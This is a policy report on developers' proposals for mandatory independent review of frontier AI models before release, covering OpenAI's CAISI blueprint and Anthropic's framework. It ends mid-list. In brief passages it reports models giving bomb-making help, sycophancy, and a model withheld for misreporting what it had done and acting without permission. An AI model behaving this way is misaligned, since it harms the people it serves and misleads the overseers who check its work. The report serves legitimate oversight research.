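# Independent review of frontier AI systems before release: what developers have proposed

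## What is independent review before release, and how did developers come to ask for it?

Independent review before release means that people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before its public release. The reviewers may come from a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a private firm. They may test the model, test its safeguards, or judge whether the evidence supports the company's own account of the risks. The practice concerns a small number of very capable models and the few companies that build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

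For several years these companies let outsiders review their systems at the companies' own discretion, mostly under private contracts. In 2026 developers began asking for the law to require review, and all three companies published detailed proposals for how such reviews should work.

### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. There is no settled definition of exactly which models qualify, and the choice of definition determines whose models come up for review. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable one that could have abilities that severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They conceded that this was too loose for a regulator to apply and suggested the amount of computing power spent on training as a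 first stand-in. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead include any general-purpose system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so the threshold rises as the field advances.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do (its capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network) or what it tends to do (its propensities, such as deceiving its user when it has the chance). Capabilities and propensities require different tests. *Red-teaming* is a looser exercise in which people attack a model to try to make it misbehave. *Safeguards* are measures meant to prevent a model's abilities from causing harm: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

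The *evaluator* is the organisation that carries out a review. Some evaluators are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which mainly studies what models can do on their own. Two are government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

Two kinds of company document appear often in this report. A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes alongside a model, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place.

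An *audit* is more demanding than an evaluation. The auditor uses non-public information to check a company's claims and conduct against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing requires rigour and deep access to such information. By that definition, it did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they saw a few early examples of its lowest grade.

### Three jobs under one name

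"External review" can mean at least three things, and a company that has arranged any one of them can truthfully announce that it has had external review.

- **Testing the model.** The evaluator gets access to the model and runs its own tests. Access usually means an API, the kind of connection through which customers' software sends requests to a model, and often the evaluator works with a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved at some point in its training. The result is a finding about behaviour: the model could or could not do this task under these conditions.
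- **Checking the developer's risk claims.** The developer argues that the risk from its model is low, perhaps because the model lacks some ability or because monitoring would catch it in time. The outsider goes through the evidence and the reasoning and judges whether the conclusion follows. METR did this with a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first true audits in the field.
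- **Checking that the developer follows its own rules.** A safety framework promises certain tests, thresholds and approvals. Whether they happened, in the right order and before the right deadline, is a question about the company. To answer it a reviewer needs records and interviews with staff more than access to the model.

A good result on one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others. A model can score reassuringly low on a test of weapons knowledge even though the company's argument about its monitoring has serious gaps. A company can also comply fully with a lax framework, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure a developer against the law and the industry's best practice as well as its own policies. They surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that outside assessments overwhelmingly dealt with the model. Few covered the safeguards, and fewer still covered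 how the company made its decisions.

### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their models heavily and know them better than anyone else does. The argument for bringing in outsiders is that developers face commercial pressure and have blind spots, and that much of the evidence never becomes public.

Developers face commercial pressure when they decide whether their own products are too dangerous to sell, because they compete with rivals on capability and speed. Brundage and colleagues describe how a company's safety team can come under pressure to test less, or to sign off early, so that the launch date holds. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) points to the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed data on the harm their products did. The comparison establishes a motive but doesn't show whether any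 AI developer has acted on it. The Boeing 737 MAX is perhaps the closer case. Brundage and colleagues blame those crashes partly on a system that let the manufacturer certify much of its own work, so the problem was deference to the manufacturer more than concealment.

Even a company with no commercial motive would have blind spots. People might ask a general-purpose model to do more things than any single team can test, and users have often discovered abilities after a model's release that its developers had missed. Close-knit teams also tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Companies also lack some of the relevant expertise. Judging whether a model's advice would really help someone build a biological weapon takes knowledge that may exist in only a few government bodies, and some of it is classified.

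Anyone can try a released model, but hardly anyone outside the company can try the version without filters or a model kept for internal use, or rerun the tests that a system card reports. A reader of the card usually cannot tell the conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Publishing more would help only partly, because developers have sound reasons to withhold some details, such as exactly how a model might assist with a chemical weapon, and much of the rest would mean little to a lay reader. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an independent expert has to see the confidential material and report on it, much as an accountant examines a company's books on behalf of its shareholders.

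Independent review also has drawbacks. Giving outsiders deep access creates more ways for a model or the secrets of its training to leak. Review takes time and money, so if only some companies accept it, they bear the expense and release later than their competitors. A weak review may also do more harm than none. Anderljung and Smith's group cites Enron, whose auditors missed years of fraud while their presence reassured investors. These are strong reasons to be careful about who reviews, how deeply and under what terms, but they do little to justify relying on self-assessment, which has the same weaknesses and no outside check.

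### Calls and pledges, 2023 to 2024

Staff at the developers were making this case in public by 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, eight of whom listed an AI developer among their affiliations: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (who also held university posts) at OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. According to a note on the first page, authorship did not imply endorsement by anyone's employer, so the paper is evidence of what some people inside these companies thought, but it did not bind any company.

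Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but predicted that it would fall short. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, a requirement that developers register with and report to a regulator, and some means of enforcement, possibly a licence for releasing a frontier model. Their minimum standards included scrutiny by outside experts, risk assessments before release, rules that tie release to the assessed risk, and fresh assessments when new information turns up. Brundage, then at OpenAI, later led the 2026 paper on auditing from outside the company.

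In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made much milder pledges to the US government, in a set of voluntary commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The introduction mentions subjecting AI systems to external testing and making the results public, but the numbered commitment that follows is narrower. In it, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, with help from independent experts, for major public releases. This applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a new model that only equalled GPT-4 was not covered. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests they had run. PBS observed at the time that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing or hold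 the companies to account.

Anthropic went further in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, a post of March 2024. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company already tested its own models and had committed to releasing only those that passed. The post called this kind of testing "insufficient" because it left the decision to a single private company. Anthropic expected that some form of third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement for releasing AI models widely, and it sketched a two-stage design. A quick, broad automated screening would err on the side of raising alarms, and human experts would then examine any flagged model more thoroughly. The regime would apply only to the largest systems, and the law would require few tests.

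Anthropic said in the post that it did not know what the right standards were, and it thought companies and governments would have to find out by trial. It worried that a test that was easy to run but inaccurate would achieve nothing, and that an accurate test that was hard to run would favour rich companies over small ones. It wanted the same tests to apply to models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, and it admitted that as a seller of closed models it was not impartial. That admission is relevant to the rest of this history, because every developer that proposes a rule for reviewing models also competes with the companies the rule would apply to.

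The pledges became international on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Chinese and Middle Eastern firms, signed a common text at a summit in Seoul. The text, copied in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each would also define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The text is stronger than the White House one on most points, but its commitment on outside testing is qualified. Companies should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate" when assessing risks. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in what the text treats as separate tasks: assessing the risks, judging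 whether the framework is adequate, and checking that the company adheres to it. A company could meet this commitment by truthfully stating that outsiders had no part in any of them.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were still voluntary, but they named the reviewer, which the 2023 pledges had not done.

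### What outsiders actually got

Practice lagged well behind. A survey of the developers' public statements in spring 2024 found very little access for evaluators before release. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their launches in the first half of 2023 and, as far as the public record showed, had received no special access since. Google DeepMind had given the UK institute only minimal access to a model. It had also paid outside groups to test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro over several weeks, and had let them turn the safety filters down or off.

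The survey also distinguished external red-teaming from testing by an evaluation organisation. It estimated that in red-teaming, several specialists might each spend about ten hours trying to provoke a model into something dangerous, while an evaluation organisation brings a suite of tests that took perhaps ten thousand hours to develop. These are one observer's rough figures, but the difference would still be large if they were well off. A company could fulfil the White House pledge with red-teaming alone, so the pledge requires less than it first seems to.

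Accounts differed on what the companies had promised. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four big developers had agreed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their systems to testing before deployment. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK institute that access. The survey's author could find no specific commitment behind such reports and suspected that journalists and officials had read too much into a summit session on safety testing. The companies did not clarify what they had agreed to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Anthropic had called for a testing regime only weeks earlier, a position that is compatible with Clark's remark but in slight tension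 with it. The company had reported that its work with METR required significant engineering support from Anthropic.

By the end of 2025, outside review had improved but remained uneven. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK and US institutes had found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In a few cases the institutes had seen internal documents or a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before reaching an answer. But most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. Contracts were confidential and varied, and some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them. Companies also often updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again, so a finding could be out of date within weeks.

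The developers' frameworks had come to use similar language about outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected the relevant passages. In Anthropic's policy, external parties carry out evaluations "as appropriate". Google DeepMind uses the same phrase for the external evaluations that feed into its risk assessments. OpenAI commits to working with third parties "when available and feasible". None of these passages specifies who decides what is appropriate or feasible, so in practice the company decides. The wording may be innocent, since in 2025 there were few qualified evaluators and the methods were immature, and a firm promise might have been impossible to keep. But it also allows a company to skip outside testing simply because the timing is inconvenient.

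### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models without involving a third party, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

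In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which it tested OpenAI's models. A Claude-based program simulated users and situations over thousands of long conversations. Claude then scored the transcripts, and staff read a portion themselves. o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests when their standing instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed help with improvised bombs and with planning attacks on sporting events, in most cases after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering and agreeing with the user.

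OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at keeping to their standing instructions when users tried to talk them out of it. They resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced false statements but also made the models less useful.

Every model in the exercise was already on sale, so this was not review before release. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and both companies warned against precise comparisons. A direct competitor is also an odd choice of independent judge. Still, the exercise gives a little evidence about developers' blind spots. OpenAI wrote that most of what Anthropic found matched problems it was already working on, but that some of the tests covered areas it had not prioritized, such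 as whether a model will report its operator's wrongdoing to the press without being asked. This suggests that a capable outsider mostly confirms what the developer already knows and adds a few findings, whose value depends on how dangerous the models are.

In spring 2026, the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, led developers to call for legally required review. In 2024 Anthropic had predicted such a law, and in 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation* had argued for government enforcement, but developers were now asking for a law without delay. Mandatory review also answered an objection to voluntary review that Brundage and colleagues had raised in January 2026: the responsible companies carry its costs, and the public stays exposed to whichever developer takes the least care. A US executive order followed in June, and during the year OpenAI, Anthropic and Google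 DeepMind each proposed their own scheme.

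## What has OpenAI proposed?

OpenAI wants US law to require a government evaluation of the most capable models before their public release, but it does not want the government to have the power to block it. The main source for this position is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a nine-page blueprint for a federal law. Its call for mandatory evaluation went beyond that week's executive order, which relied on voluntary testing.

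The blueprint covers only the most serious dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models that escape human control; and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

### How the evaluation would work

OpenAI proposes that Congress strengthen CAISI before giving it new duties. The agency would get a permanent legal basis, secure funding and a director who reports to the Secretary of Commerce or another cabinet-level official. It could hire quickly and at competitive pay, and experienced AI researchers could work there temporarily. National security agencies would supply staff and data, and CAISI would get access to computers cleared for classified work.

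The evaluation would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity to carry it out. It would then run as follows:

1. A developer with one of the most capable models gives CAISI access before public release. The law would set thresholds for when a later version needs a fresh evaluation, so that minor updates need not wait.
2. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. It then assesses the risk of the system that the public would actually get, safeguards included.
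3. CAISI recommends mitigations, meaning changes that would reduce the risk. It cannot approve or block the release.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes CAISI's findings along with its own response to them.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, for example because it is short of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty.

Suppose CAISI finds that users can easily get around a model's filter on biological weapons advice, and recommends a stronger one. The developer could install it, limit the release to vetted customers, or launch the model unchanged and explain why. Any of these would satisfy the evaluation requirement if the developer published the finding and its response. OpenAI gives no figure for the deadline or for the capability level at which the rule would apply.

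### Audits and periodic assessments

The blueprint also proposes two kinds of outside scrutiny that do not depend on a release. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the safety requirements, including whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Private organisations certified by CAISI would periodically carry out technical assessments of developers above a capability threshold.

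| | CAISI evaluation | Annual audit | Periodic technical assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before public release | Every year | At intervals not yet specified |
| Reviewer | CAISI | Independent auditor hired by the developer | CAISI-certified organisation |
| Subject | One model, its safeguards and the resulting risk | Compliance, internal controls and governance | AI-driven AI research, internal deployment, security and monitoring |
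| Results | Developer publishes the findings and its response | Recipient not specified | Go to CAISI |

Only the CAISI evaluation is a pre-release review, but the periodic assessments may matter as much. A developer can use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it, or without ever selling it. An evaluation triggered by public release would come too late to inform the government about that use. OpenAI therefore gives priority to assessing progress towards recursive self-improvement and highly capable internal deployments.

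OpenAI acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that progress. CAISI would have to develop the methods with developers, academics and security agencies. Developers would then share their own measurements, and the certified assessors would check them. From September OpenAI also offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company (covered in a later section).

### Why OpenAI wants no veto

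OpenAI proposes a deadline for reviews and an exemption for minor updates partly to protect *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing models in steps and using lessons from each release to improve the next. An open-ended review would interrupt this process.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, later offered a supporting example. A model trained for long-running tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. The case is good evidence that pre-deployment tests miss problems, but weaker evidence for quick public release, because OpenAI found the problems while only its own staff were using the model.

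OpenAI also objects to a single gatekeeper, arguing that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise. It wants companies to remain free to share models with other evaluators before or during CAISI's review. The policy writer Dean W. Ball welcomed the blueprint on similar grounds. He thought the way to keep evaluation from becoming a licensing regime was to have a civilian agency do the testing, mostly without classified methods. He saw a greater risk of such a regime in the executive order's classified process.

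OpenAI's appeal to democracy is harder to reconcile with its blueprint. OpenAI writes that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks, "not private companies acting alone", but the blueprint would have a private company make every release decision. These positions are compatible if elected bodies make the general rules and companies apply them, as happens in many industries. CAISI's proposed role roughly fits this arrangement, since it would give policymakers the information they need to judge whether safeguards are adequate and how fast AI development should go. But if CAISI warned that a particular model posed an imminent danger, the government could act on the warning only if Congress passed a new law or the executive found some other power to use.

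### What would happen to state laws

OpenAI wants the federal law to *preempt*, or override, state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. It would build the federal law on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law established the core disclosure duties, and Illinois added independent verification. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for this process, in which states converge on common rules and Congress then adopts them.

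OpenAI wanted uniform rules before it published the blueprint. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), warned states against "mission creep" into highly technical reviews. He thought federal experts were better placed to carry out these reviews because they have access to classified systems.

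People who liked much of OpenAI's blueprint objected most to its proposal to preempt state law. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the document a serious starting point but worried about giving up all state action on frontier risk in return for modest federal rules. He feared that Congress might weaken the rules and never return to the subject, and that the executive might enforce them selectively. He reported that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin was similarly wary.

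### How far the requirement would bind

The most detailed examination of the design is Fatima Faisal Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a line-by-line markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Khan set aside OpenAI's motives and asked what the framework would need to work.

Khan found that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models, the whistleblower protections and the liability rules all depend on that term. Such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

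Congress could probably close this gap by adopting a definition like those in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also sorts capabilities into tiers. In cyber offense, for example, the top tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Khan herself observes that Congress could copy the definitions in SB 53.

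Measurement is a harder problem. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so agreeing on what counts as severe harm would not tell CAISI how to test whether a model might cause it. Khan adds that whoever designs the tests largely determines what the law means in practice. If CAISI relies on developers for both methods and data, a neutral statute could end up depending on the industry's own benchmarks.

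Her more damaging objection is that the rule depends on CAISI's capacity. The duty to undergo evaluation begins only when CAISI is ready, and then lapses for any model that CAISI cannot finish evaluating in time. The rule would therefore be weakest when several powerful models arrived together and overloaded the agency. The draft House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. At that level, Khan expects the main constraints to be the cost of experts, who can earn far more in industry, and of classified computing facilities. She suggests matching the funding to the number of evaluations, or replacing the automatic permission to release with a time-limited extension.

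Khan also questions whether certified private assessors are necessary. She argues that with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments itself, sooner and more independently. Elsewhere in government, she says, private assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. She accepts that a mixture might be reasonable, since the number of assessments could grow as developers produce more versions and internal deployments.

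OpenAI anticipated part of this criticism. It asks Congress to phase in CAISI's responsibilities and to provide the people, money and powers each one requires. It also places preemption after the federal framework is "in place", which seems to address Khan's fear that state laws will be removed before their replacement works. But a framework can be legally in place for years before CAISI is ready to evaluate anything. Congress could narrow that gap by immediately copying the states' disclosure and reporting duties, which do not depend on CAISI, and by delaying preemption of anything that does.

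### What if CAISI says a model is too dangerous?

The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Mowshowitz, noticed that OpenAI does not say clearly what should happen if CAISI's tests, or the company's own, suggest that a model is too dangerous to release. Khan concludes that "mandatory" nearly means "advisory". In her account, CAISI would in practice be a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement.

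Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would have a legal duty to put appropriate safeguards in place and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable, with enforceable consequences if they failed. They would get no blanket protection from liability for severe harm. A company that launched a model against CAISI's advice would leave a public record that it knew of the danger, which a regulator or an injured party could use against it. That risk might be enough to make most companies follow the advice.

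OpenAI also wants federal agencies to ban frontier systems from their computers unless the systems have undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would put some pressure on developers to have their models evaluated. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed the deadline could sell it to the public but might be unable to sell it to federal agencies. The ban would be less effective against a model that CAISI had evaluated and found dangerous, because the proposal requires an evaluation but does not say the model must pass.

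OpenAI also has an internal rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The company decides what is acceptable, and under its framework it "may" seek the views of outside experts but is not required to. In September, OpenAI held back a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This shows that a developer will sometimes stop a release on its own. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case is therefore a poor test of whether a developer would hold back a model that is dangerous in a few people's hands but excellent for everyone else.

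Khan thinks disclosure and liability are workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophic risks. A lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. Lehane wrote in July that a stronger CAISI could shift safety policy towards preventing harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Under OpenAI's design, CAISI could help prevent harm by finding problems early, but if the developer rejected its advice, safety would still depend mostly on accountability afterwards.

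Mowshowitz expects that a sufficiently alarming result would prompt the executive to intervene whether or not the law authorised it, and that the major developers would take the hint. Events in June and July 2026 lend this some support. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and that OpenAI had agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026) reports Altman's statement that the company had made "many changes" during talks with US officials. So officials can obtain concessions without a formal veto over releases. But informal pressure lacks the published criteria and deadlines that a review law could provide, which weakens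 the claim that leaving out a veto protects companies from arbitrary control.

### OpenAI's statements since June

OpenAI's later statements were more urgent and covered earlier stages of development, but as of early December 2026 the company had not proposed letting CAISI or any other outside body block a release.

On 1 July Altman proposed a US-led international forum in a Financial Times article, having raised the idea with heads of government at a G7 lunch two weeks earlier. The forum would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE reports that he cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models, and said the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs". Conditional access would give participants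 a reason to comply, but Altman left open how the rules would be enforced. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to take up the offer only if the standards were enforceable and civil society also had a part in setting them.

On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning. The company referred to the June blueprint for the details and added that governments should establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. This is the nearest OpenAI has come to accepting an outside limit on its decisions, but Lehane did not specify who would judge whether a company had met the bar or who could compel it to stop. He wrote that OpenAI expected to support bills that materially raised safety standards even if it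 would have designed them differently, which leaves it room to accept a stronger law than the one it proposed.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's demands. Such a rule could be a real barrier to release, but Lehane's post mentions the "alignment-evaluation gate" only as a step OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before wider internal use. The Next Web also argued that large developers already do everything on the list, so the rules would burden smaller rivals more. Lehane answered that the requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. That would spare most small firms, but a company trying to join the frontier would still bear the full cost of compliance once it got there.

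The same post softened OpenAI's position on the states' role. In July, Lehane wanted states to leave technical review to federal experts. In September, he endorsed California's SB 813, which would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. He still preferred a federal system but thought California could lay the groundwork while Congress failed to act.

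In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

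OpenAI's guidelines give its own senior leaders a veto over training runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims. OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect at the time of the report.

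An internal veto would bring scrutiny to an earlier stage than the June proposal for CAISI evaluations covers, and it may stop a dangerous run faster than any government agency could. But the people who hold the veto work for the company whose schedule they would be delaying. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the same approach to every stage from training to public deployment. A model must pass a safety review to advance, and the company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

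In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and offered a starting point for shared safety standards. Limiting capability goes much further than reviewing individual models, and someone would need the authority to enforce the limit on a developer that disagreed.

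## What has Anthropic proposed?

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that US law require the largest AI developers to submit their models and risk assessments to independent evaluators, and that the government have some way of stopping dangerous models. It appeared in June, the same month as OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI proposes a government evaluation before each major release but would leave the decision to the developer. Anthropic would let the government overrule the developer, but its framework does not require an outside review of each new model before release.

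In 2024, Anthropic predicted mandatory testing, but the laws it supported until 2026 mostly required disclosure. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the worst dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety framework, where, under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort could go into items that turned out to matter very little.

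Amodei concluded from Claude Mythos Preview that the risks had become concrete enough for binding rules. According to Anthropic's summary page *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He thought biological risks might soon follow.

### Which developers and risks the law would cover

The rules would apply only to developers that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

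A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold is for the total used to train a model, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A common approximation of this total for language models is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and matches Meta's own figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 (2023) took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

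GPT-4 already exceeded the compute threshold three years before Anthropic proposed it, so the compute test does little to single out the most capable models of 2026. The financial tests mainly determine which developers the rules would cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicted that the rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

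The compute test can also miss a capable model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same approximation gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the threshold, yet the model nearly matched the leading systems of its day on many tests. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. It suggests adding a capability-based threshold over time, and it wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

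Developers would have to test for four kinds of risk:

- **Biological weapons.**
- **Offensive cyber operations.**
- **Loss of control.**
- **Automated research and development**, where AI does research that could accelerate or amplify the other three risks.

Anthropic's list of risks leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's blueprint includes. Anthropic chose risks that it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and it expects the list to change. It defines "catastrophic risk" as California's SB 53 does, which avoids the gap that Khan found in OpenAI's blueprint.

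### What the evaluator would see and publish

The evaluator's work would centre on a *risk report*, in which the developer assesses the overall danger from all its models. Anthropic wants developers to publish one at least every six months. It would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. The developer would describe how each kind of harm might happen, what its models can do, which safeguards it has, and how much risk remains.

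A system card would still accompany a new model if the model was materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. Developers would also report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days and certify every year that they had followed their own safety frameworks.

Each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluating organisation could have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the work could have no major conflicts of interest. Anthropic leaves open what "qualified" means, but suggests that the government publish standards and explore a licensing system. It also suggests ways to prevent evaluator shopping, such as random assignment, which a later section examines.

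The evaluator would receive the latest risk report and the system cards without redactions, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review that covered:

- whether the risk report contained enough information;
- how rigorous the analysis was;
- whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate, and whether they mattered to the conclusions;
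- whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim, especially about the level of risk.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as national security material or a model's architecture, cost or size. It could generally publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

The proposed review would mainly check the developer's risk claims, though access to the models would let the evaluator run some of its own tests. Anthropic doesn't specify how long the access should last, whether it includes versions without safeguards, or how often "regularly" means.

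### When the government could step in

Under any version of the law, the agency could seek fines from a developer that skipped a required evaluation, failed to publish a safety framework or failed to report an incident. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. The law would also prohibit deliberately false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and would protect employees from retaliation for reporting problems in good faith.

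Anthropic is less definite about the power to stop a model. It believes there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, and it offers lawmakers a set of options. In the main one, an agency reads the system cards, risk reports and independent reviews, and may act if it finds any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
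2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

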